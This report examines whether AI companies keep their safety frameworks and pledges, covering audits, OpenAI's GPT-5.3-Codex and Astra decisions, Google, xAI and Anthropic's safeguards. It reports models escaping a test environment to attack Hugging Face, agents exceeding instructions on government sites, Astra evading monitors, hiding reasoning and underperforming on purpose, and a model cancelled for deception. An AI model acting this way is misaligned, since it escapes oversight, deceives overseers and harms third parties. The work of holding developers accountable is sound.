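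The emphasis is different, though. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere, but not how seriously its leaders take them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he's right, Anthropic presents itself to investors as a more ordinary company than it does in its safety documents. This could be legal caution, or Anthropic's leaders may expect some shareholders to object to expensive safeguards.

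Those shareholders had reason to ask because, before the filing appeared, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had told investors to check whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models. An analyst who thought the policy was only for show would have had no reason to worry about that.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In October, Nolan reports, it warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The two statements are compatible, because the report assesses existing models and the warning is partly about future ones, but someone who read only the report would be more confident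 about the models' safety than someone who read both.

The other passage matters more for how the policy works. Whether Anthropic must get an outside review depends partly on whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. But *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". If so, the company could pass the point where the review becomes compulsory without knowing it. Anthropic has been honest with investors about this weakness, which could undermine one of its own rules.

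### Customers, recruits and the press

The sharpest difference between what audiences were told dates from 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy. It told customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products", while people who were worried about AI, some of them deciding where to work, heard about a commitment to pause. Yew and Judge take the statement to customers as a sign that such frameworks may change little in practice.

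Both messages could be true. No model on sale in 2023 was near the level at which Anthropic had promised to pause, so customers had no reason to worry yet. But each audience heard the message it wanted and had little reason to ask about the other. Anthropic (2025) also described the policy to governments, presenting it in its Transparency Hub as part of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments.

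Journalists have sometimes heard a firmer version of a safety policy than its text supports. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, but by then the duty to slow down depended on what competitors were doing. The description may be the newspaper's own, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the earlier promise to slow down still stood.

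OpenAI's statements to investors can't be compared in the same way because it filed its draft prospectus confidentially. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects its offering in 2027. The best glimpse of what people at OpenAI said in private comes from company emails that the New York Times described in the week of the Joint Commitment. According to Duball, staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models months before the Hugging Face breach, and the company ignored them. The week the Times described the emails, OpenAI signed a pledge to give its oversight staff enough power to do their jobs.

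## Audits of whether companies did what they said

The most direct way to find out whether a company meant a promise is to check whether the company kept it. Few people have tried this systematically, partly because so many promises concern things only the company can see.

### The White House pledges of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The pledges contain eight commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.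 Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit the 17% in its abstract.)

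The companies' results on particular indicators show how many different things a score can mean.

| What the company promised | Companies that got credit | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Companies advertise this anyway |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | All belonged to the same government-run consortium |
| Mark AI-made audio and images (four indicators) | 14 got full marks | Half the signers made no such models, so had little to do |
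| Share information with the government | 2 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government institute access to their models |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Only Anthropic said it had one |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | The pledge doesn't say what would count |

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies that carried out 80% of the indicators and published evidence for two thirds of those would average 53%, the same as companies that carried out 53% and published evidence for all of them.

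OpenAI scored zero for an insider-threat programme, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions "Insider-Risk programs" among its defences. OpenAI may have started them after 2024, or it may have had them all along without saying so in a document the researchers found. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private, though Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

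The scoring can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for steps that fit a commitment even if the company was also doing something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also do not show that signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did to meet it and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

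The study is now mostly useful as a historical baseline. Its evidence predates the safety frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and it covers models that the companies have since replaced. Later scorecards, including the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, use different indicators, so they can't show whether companies have become better at keeping the 2023 pledges.

The nearest follow-up, by The Midas Project (2025), checked a different set of promises, made by sixteen companies in Seoul, to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. Nine days after the summit opened, it reported that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. That finding groups Meta, which had published a framework a week before the summit, with companies that had published nothing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a later count that is easier to interpret.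 By December 2025, twenty companies had made the promise and twelve had published policies, so at least eight signers still had none.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project also checks whether companies keep specific promises when they release models. Its best-documented complaint is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity.

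OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists four things the company must do when a model reaches that threshold: secure the model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and contribute to better cyber defence. The misalignment safeguards apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model, and are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research.

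OpenAI had clearly worked on its safeguards against misuse. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking one part of them and found six ways to get forbidden help on every sample request they tried. OpenAI decided that these workarounds didn't need to delay the launch because it had other layers of protection.

OpenAI had done less about misalignment. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but the system checked their activity after the fact and couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it is supposed to show that its protections are good enough, but argued that it didn't have to produce one. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range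 autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had come to the same conclusion.

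The critics have the better reading, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. The framework's table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column mentions long-range autonomy in describing a model that could escape OpenAI's controls. Since the safeguards against misalignment address that risk, one could argue that they too are required only for models with long-range autonomy. But the safeguards column contains no such condition. In a separate table, OpenAI also says that a model with long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area should have a misalignment safeguards report. If the cybersecurity row also required long-range autonomy, its safeguards requirement would add very little. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the framework was new and nobody had a release to defend, also identified cybersecurity as the only category that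 triggers safeguards against misalignment.

A bigger difficulty for OpenAI is that it used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because its tests could not rule that out. On autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, while admitting that it had no robust test and was using substitutes. Its system card also reports that American government testers saw the model produce novel results after "tens of hours of analysis". People may have directed that work, so the results don't prove long-range autonomy, but they make it harder to rule out. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as cyber ability, it would probably have been required to have the safeguards even on its own reading.

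OpenAI disclosed all this itself, which counts in its favour, since a company trying to hide a breach would hardly have volunteered that its monitoring fell short. But it announced its interpretation of the rule in the same document as the release, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. The Midas Project argues that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it beforehand.

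California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. Then, in July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer apply the argument about autonomy to them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say whether the models had reached its Critical threshold.

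In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

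That is much closer to what the critics had said OpenAI was obliged to do in February. This doesn't show that the safeguards they wanted in February would have prevented the July attack, which involved different models during a security test. But OpenAI evidently could build stronger monitoring, despite the considerable burden, once it had a strong enough reason.

California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigators. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. The suit mainly concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on state laws on unfair business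 practices and public nuisance, so a court could decide it without ruling on what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The same argument may not arise again under California's AI law, because in May OpenAI designated a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework for that law. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to the model "as appropriate". A watchdog would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

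### Google's Deep Think update

Whether Google did what it said depends on what counts as a new model. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

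The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had run "additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the launch was safe. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

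The comparison of scores is somewhat unfair, since part of the gap may come from the extra reasoning time rather than the update. Still, a jump of more than 50 points makes it reasonable to ask whether performance had materially increased. Google's first reply doesn't address that question, because its rule depends on how much performance improves, and an update can improve an existing model a great deal. Its second reply does, because if Google ran adequate tests before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate. The remaining complaint would then be that outsiders couldn't see the results.

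On that account, Google was at most a week late in publishing, a smaller lapse than in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results. Its statement about which model Deep Think was using may be more serious. If The Midas Project is right, Google gave a watchdog a false answer to a direct question about safety testing. The timing of the next release suggests the answer was false but doesn't prove it, and the spokesperson could have been misinformed. Google could settle the matter by publishing which version of the model it tested and when.

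### xAI's deadline and its limit on dishonesty

xAI published only a draft by the Seoul deadline in February 2025, which The Midas Project describes as mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version that August, six months late.

This version contained xAI's limit on dishonesty, a rate below 50% on MASK. MASK tests whether models under pressure contradict what they appear to believe. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

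xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. The Midas Project answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. One can see why xAI might care less about how a coding tool answers questions on MASK. But if dishonesty in conversation tells us little about a coding model, the sensible response is to set a different test for coding models, and xAI's reply, as The Midas Project reports it, offers no substitute.

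xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. Perhaps the company worked to bring the rate down, in which case the limit was doing its job. But a result that close to the line is hard to rely on. On a test with 1,000 questions, for example, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so the model's true rate could easily be above 50%. A company that can run the test several times, or choose among several versions of a model, can also pick the result that passes.

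### Sorting the cases

People tend to use "broken promises" for four different kinds of failure. In a strict breach, the text clearly required something and the company didn't do it. In a disputed reading, the company and its critics disagree about what the text required. In late compliance, the company did what the text required, but after it was due. In the fourth kind, the company defines a rule's scope to exclude the model it wants to release.

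| Case | Best description | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signers with no framework by December 2025 | Breach | Evidence that a company had joined too recently, or had left the agreement |
| OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading, probably a breach | An early draft showing that OpenAI always meant autonomy to be a condition |
| Google and Deep Think | Disputed reading, or late publication | Dated results showing what Google tested before the launch |
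| xAI's framework | Late compliance | Nothing, since the dates are public |
| xAI and Grok Code Fast 1 | Scope set to avoid the rule | An exemption for coding models that xAI wrote before it knew the score |

Lateness is the weakest sign of insincerity. People are often late with things they intend to do, and a new company may not have anyone assigned to write a framework. A draft full of placeholders is a little worse than a delay, because it lets the company appear to have met the deadline. Signing a pledge and then publishing nothing for a year and a half suggests that the company didn't care much about the pledge, though signing may have been one executive's decision that nobody else acted on.

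The xAI exemption is more damaging. The framework came out only a week before the release, so the model must have been nearly finished when xAI published the limit. Either the people who wrote the limit knew the model's score and published a rule the company was about to set aside, or they didn't know and the framework wasn't connected to the company's releases. An email or a dated test result could show which. Either way, the limit doesn't seem to have influenced that release.

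Disputed readings are the hardest to judge, because ambiguous sentences are common in long documents and most are accidental. One useful clue is how often the company's reading favours it. A company that resolved unclear clauses honestly would probably choose the stricter meaning some of the time. One clause is weak evidence, but if each meaning were equally likely to be right, five clauses would all favour an honest company only about 3% of the time. In the same release, OpenAI also chose the stricter option when it accepted the High label for cybersecurity without being sure that the model deserved it. That looks more like a company whose framework influences its decisions but is set aside where following it is most awkward than one that ignores its framework altogether.

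Nobody complains when a company reads an unclear rule strictly, so those cases rarely reach a watchdog's records. Even five self-serving readings in a row could therefore give a misleading picture of how companies usually read unclear rules.

### What nobody records

Watchdogs look for and publish failures, while companies look for and publish successes. Most compliance is dull and no one outside the company sees it, such as an engineer running a required test, a manager restricting access to a file, or a committee asking for another week. We therefore can't use the Midas Project's collection of cases to estimate how often companies break their promises.

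Suppose, to take invented numbers, that watchdogs have found five breaches. That is a failure rate of 20% if the companies had 25 occasions to keep or break a promise, but 1% if they had 500. Watchdogs also miss breaches. If they catch only one in ten, there were 50, or 10% of the 500. The public list of cases is consistent with all of these rates, which would support very different opinions of the industry.

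OpenAI's disclosures offer some evidence of how much companies leave out. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of worrying behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Two months later the California attorney general said that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures measure different things, and some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. But OpenAI chose which six to describe in public, while the larger number came out through an investigation by a state that could issue subpoenas.

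The public list is also skewed towards companies that document their work. For example, the case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex came largely from OpenAI's own system card.

The studies so far have complementary weaknesses. Wang and colleagues checked every promise on their list rather than picking only the failures, but they could see only what companies had published. The Midas Project examines releases in detail, but it chooses ones where something seems to have gone wrong.

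A better audit would pick promises at random and check them against internal records. If an auditor checked 30 of a company's promises this way and found that it had kept them all, we could be about 95% confident that it was breaking fewer than one in ten. But we would still know little about whether it keeps its most demanding promises, since most of the 30 would probably be easy to keep, like publishing a report on time.

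## Cases where following the document was costly

A company can keep nearly all the promises in a safety framework without much sacrifice. The best-documented exceptions are the safeguards against biological weapons that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 and OpenAI's 2026 decisions about its model Astra and the planned successor.

Two questions apply to each case: what the company gave up in time, revenue or position, and whether it would have done the same without the document. Giving up any of these for a precaution is evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, as signalling theory predicts. But it is evidence that the document works as a plan only if the company would not have taken the precaution anyway.

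### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards were meant to keep users from tricking the model into giving that help and to keep outsiders from stealing the model.

For the first part, Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the official in charge of the policy, describes the other work involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. The companies that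 offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These jobs fell to departments with different managers, and many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

For the second part, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, mainly limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A large model's files are enormous, so a thief who can only send data out slowly needs much longer to steal them and is more likely to be noticed.

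Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick without "something very much like the RSP". He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that without it only some people would have cared about the goal and the protection would have been weak. He also thinks the policy caused the push on security, including much of the effort on outbound data. He is less sure that this push was good, because it may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

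### How the policy changed people's behaviour

Anthropic has called its published goals a forcing function, and Karnofsky describes how this works day to day. Everyone at the company knew leadership had publicly committed to the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, took part in decisions across the company that might affect it and met regularly with the departments involved. Anyone whose plans endangered the goal could expect objections, and possibly a complaint to someone more senior.

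Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky helped write it, and says gathering the information in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

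None of this depended on staff expecting the company to stop training models. Karnofsky doubts that the old policy ever made people sacrifice all their other objectives, and thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are strong incentives by themselves.

But people also had to believe they could reach the goal. The next levels of safeguards would probably have required Anthropic to withstand state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky noticed that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He compares this to running, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record. So the document could work as a plan for one level of safeguards and still be little more than a statement of hope for the next.

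### How far to trust an insider

Karnofsky was in a good position to know what happened. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, and different teams brought him their questions about complying with ASL-3.

He also has an interest in believing the policy worked. He helped invent this kind of policy, and his family has a large stake in Anthropic. He published the account to defend replacing the pause commitment with non-binding goals, and his account supports that argument because in it, public goals changed the company's behaviour without the threat of a pause.

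He is "pretty uncertain" whether protecting against these particular uses was worth the energy it took, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful. He also says that Anthropic would probably have met the easier reading of the security standard without the limits on outbound data. People writing only to impress usually make fewer such admissions.

Even an honest insider can't observe what would have happened without the policy, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in Karnofsky's position would credit the policy 95% of the time if it had caused the work and 50% of the time if it hadn't. His testimony should then raise the probability that the policy caused the work from 50% to about 66%, which is useful evidence but leaves plenty of doubt.

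The narrow focus of Anthropic's safeguards also suggests that the policy influenced them. Anthropic put its strongest filters on the few uses that the policy covered, and Karnofsky himself wonders whether moderate protection across more topics would have been better. A company worried mainly about customers or bad headlines would probably have spread its effort more widely. Customers also disliked having legitimate requests blocked, so commercial pressure favoured weaker filters. Project plans from before Anthropic adopted the policy could settle the matter by showing what it had intended to build.

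Oliver Habryka, replying to Karnofsky, thought the result was hardly worth boasting about. He believed someone could get past the safeguards on any company's model with roughly ten hours of effort, a minor inconvenience to anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong. If he's right, the safeguard was inadequate, but the company still did the work because its policy required it.

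Anthropic gave up mostly staff time, computing power and some customers' patience. It released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place, and there is no public evidence that it lost ground to a rival because of them. The case is therefore good evidence that a safety framework can direct what people at a company work on, but much weaker evidence about whether the company would hold back a finished model to follow the framework.

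### OpenAI's Astra, step by step

OpenAI came closer to that situation in August 2026. Its framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A milder rule, for models that have reached the Critical level or are "forecasted to reach" it, requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention halting.

The table compares what OpenAI did with what the framework required.

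| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | No halt, since no model had a Critical rating | OpenAI did more than the rule required |
| 7 August | It said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Extra safeguards if it expected Astra to reach Critical; a halt if Astra was already there | Clearly met the milder rule |
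| 18 August | It let some Astra training continue under the new controls and kept its largest planned training run on hold | The same | Depends on whether the new controls counted as the Critical standard |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run | Adequate standards and safeguards first | Consistent, if the requirements it had just introduced were adequate |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release | A judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Consistent, on OpenAI's own judgement |
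| 3 September | It released Astra and described the safeguards | Public information about tests and safeguards | Met |

The framework did not require the 7 August announcement. It commits OpenAI to giving the public information about major releases, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official saying the company had also told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI could have waited until Astra was ready if it had wanted to settle the question quietly.

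The pause is the weakest point. On 7 August OpenAI stopped only the internal work that didn't yet meet its new controls, which is the main reason sceptics think "pause" overstates it. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over several weeks. If Astra was already at the Critical level, then on a strict reading OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had finished defining those requirements.

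OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It didn't formally rate Astra as Critical until September, and the milder rule applied while it only expected the model to reach that level. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Work that already meets a new security standard isn't obviously dangerous, and stopping it would have delayed safety research too. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

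In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the High level because it could not rule that out. If it had been as cautious about Astra, the instruction to halt would have applied from 7 August. OpenAI again interpreted an unclear rule in the way that let work continue. It did not ignore the framework, but the pause was narrower than many readers would have expected from the word "halt".

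Reporters tended to describe the rule in its stronger form. An August report by Fortune (2026) said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

At launch, OpenAI admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that testers had instructed the model to do these things, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Readers may still doubt whether the risk was small enough for release. But OpenAI included the admission in a short list of the most important facts about the launch,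 which suggests that the document isn't there only to reassure people.

### What the incident caused and what the framework caused

OpenAI had a serious security failure a few weeks before it announced anything about Astra, so it might have tightened its controls regardless of what the framework required. In a briefing on 18 August, the company denied that the new measures were simply a reaction and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), presented them as part of a general tightening as models became more capable.

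That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own later account, which linked the two-week training pause to the incident. In the week that ended with the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer had also told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown had therefore begun before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

The costs can be separated by what prompted them.

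| What OpenAI gave up | What prompted it | How much, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both the incident and Astra's test results | On hold in mid-August; it restarted a large run on 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Astra's test results | A "significant number" of research tasks still paused on 18 August |
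| Computing power to monitor Astra whenever it uses tools | Astra's test results | Roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, though this varies |
| Sales of Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | Astra's test results | Access at first for a small group of testers |

Monitoring is the clearest example of the framework making a difference. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring for training and testing with tools. When the company decided that Astra might be rated Critical, it responded by extending the monitoring, for that model only, to every use with tools, including ordinary internal work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that the framework required safeguards for internal use, and that the company paused work until it complied.

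This took a lot of compute. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute each task needs, a company with a fixed supply of chips can do only about 83 tasks instead of 100. OpenAI later applied a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", and warned them that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI might have introduced some of these measures without a framework, since a model that finds unknown flaws in secure software would frighten any sensible company. The framework probably made the decision quicker and harder to argue with, because it already set the level at which ordinary precautions were no longer enough.

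The company also acted without a threshold requiring it to. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. We don't know how much that model would have earned, but the decision suggests that people at OpenAI were willing to give up a model because of what it had done, whether or not a published rule required it.

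OpenAI was also under other pressure to pause. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said that the company was making a legitimate effort and that even more researchers would leave without a pause. If employees will leave when a company ignores its safety commitments, those commitments have some force even if its leaders would rather ignore them. This holds even if OpenAI paused to keep its staff, as a sceptic might conclude.

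OpenAI also risked losing ground to its closest rival. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said it didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI slowed down anyway, but it lost little ground. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, in the same week that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models. OpenAI had given no public release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of those 27 days was delay.

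Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading AI company would unilaterally slow development significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI did slow down unilaterally, but a security failure caused much of the slowdown, which lasted weeks rather than months. It was therefore still reasonable in September to agree with his prediction.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. That is a fair answer to people who measure a pause only by its length, but it also makes the pause harder to judge, because OpenAI decided which standards were reasonable and when it had met them.

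### Danger as advertising

A company that says its model may be too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very capable. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and launched it two days later with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is ahead.

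The announcement of 7 August is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since a company could make it either as an honest warning or as publicity. A company's later actions are better evidence. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to advertise Astra's cyber abilities, we would expect it to sell them. Instead, it withheld the most advanced ones from most customers at first, and warned that false alarms might interrupt even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits would also hinder businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses. Those organisations would presumably have been among the best customers.

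Limited access can make a product more desirable, so restricting access doesn't rule out the publicity explanation. But publicity is a harder explanation to apply to the controls on training and internal use, because OpenAI could have published the same alarming test results without using 20% more computing power to monitor the model.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The incidents did not appear to expose any private information. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.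 Like the July pause, this one followed an embarrassing event, and OpenAI attributed it to the need for safeguards rather than to a threshold in its framework.

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation. The release was due in October. Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*) wrote that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks it would carry out without human help.

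Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. These faults are a particularly bad combination in a model meant to work unsupervised.

This looks like the most expensive decision of the three. OpenAI cancelled the release a day before DevDay, its developer event, and lost an uncertain amount of time. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, so it probably kept most of its investment in that model. Customers also still had something new to buy, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol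 and Luna the week before.

Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had cancelled the model to attract attention. He instead gives the company "a fair bit of credit", arguing that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety. A cancelled model also can't earn anything, although the publicity might help sell the next one. The more serious doubt is whether the framework had much to do with the decision.

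OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for dangerous models to address the risk that the model itself causes harm. One way to meet this requirement is to argue that the model has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. If GPT-6.1 was at least as capable in cybersecurity as Astra, its test results would have ruled out that argument, and OpenAI would have had to rely more heavily on monitoring, which it had just admitted a model of this class could sometimes evade.

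But a company with no safety framework might have made the same choice for commercial reasons. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or uses applications without permission, and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had ended up in other organisations' systems. Another incident soon after its second pause in training would have been very damaging.

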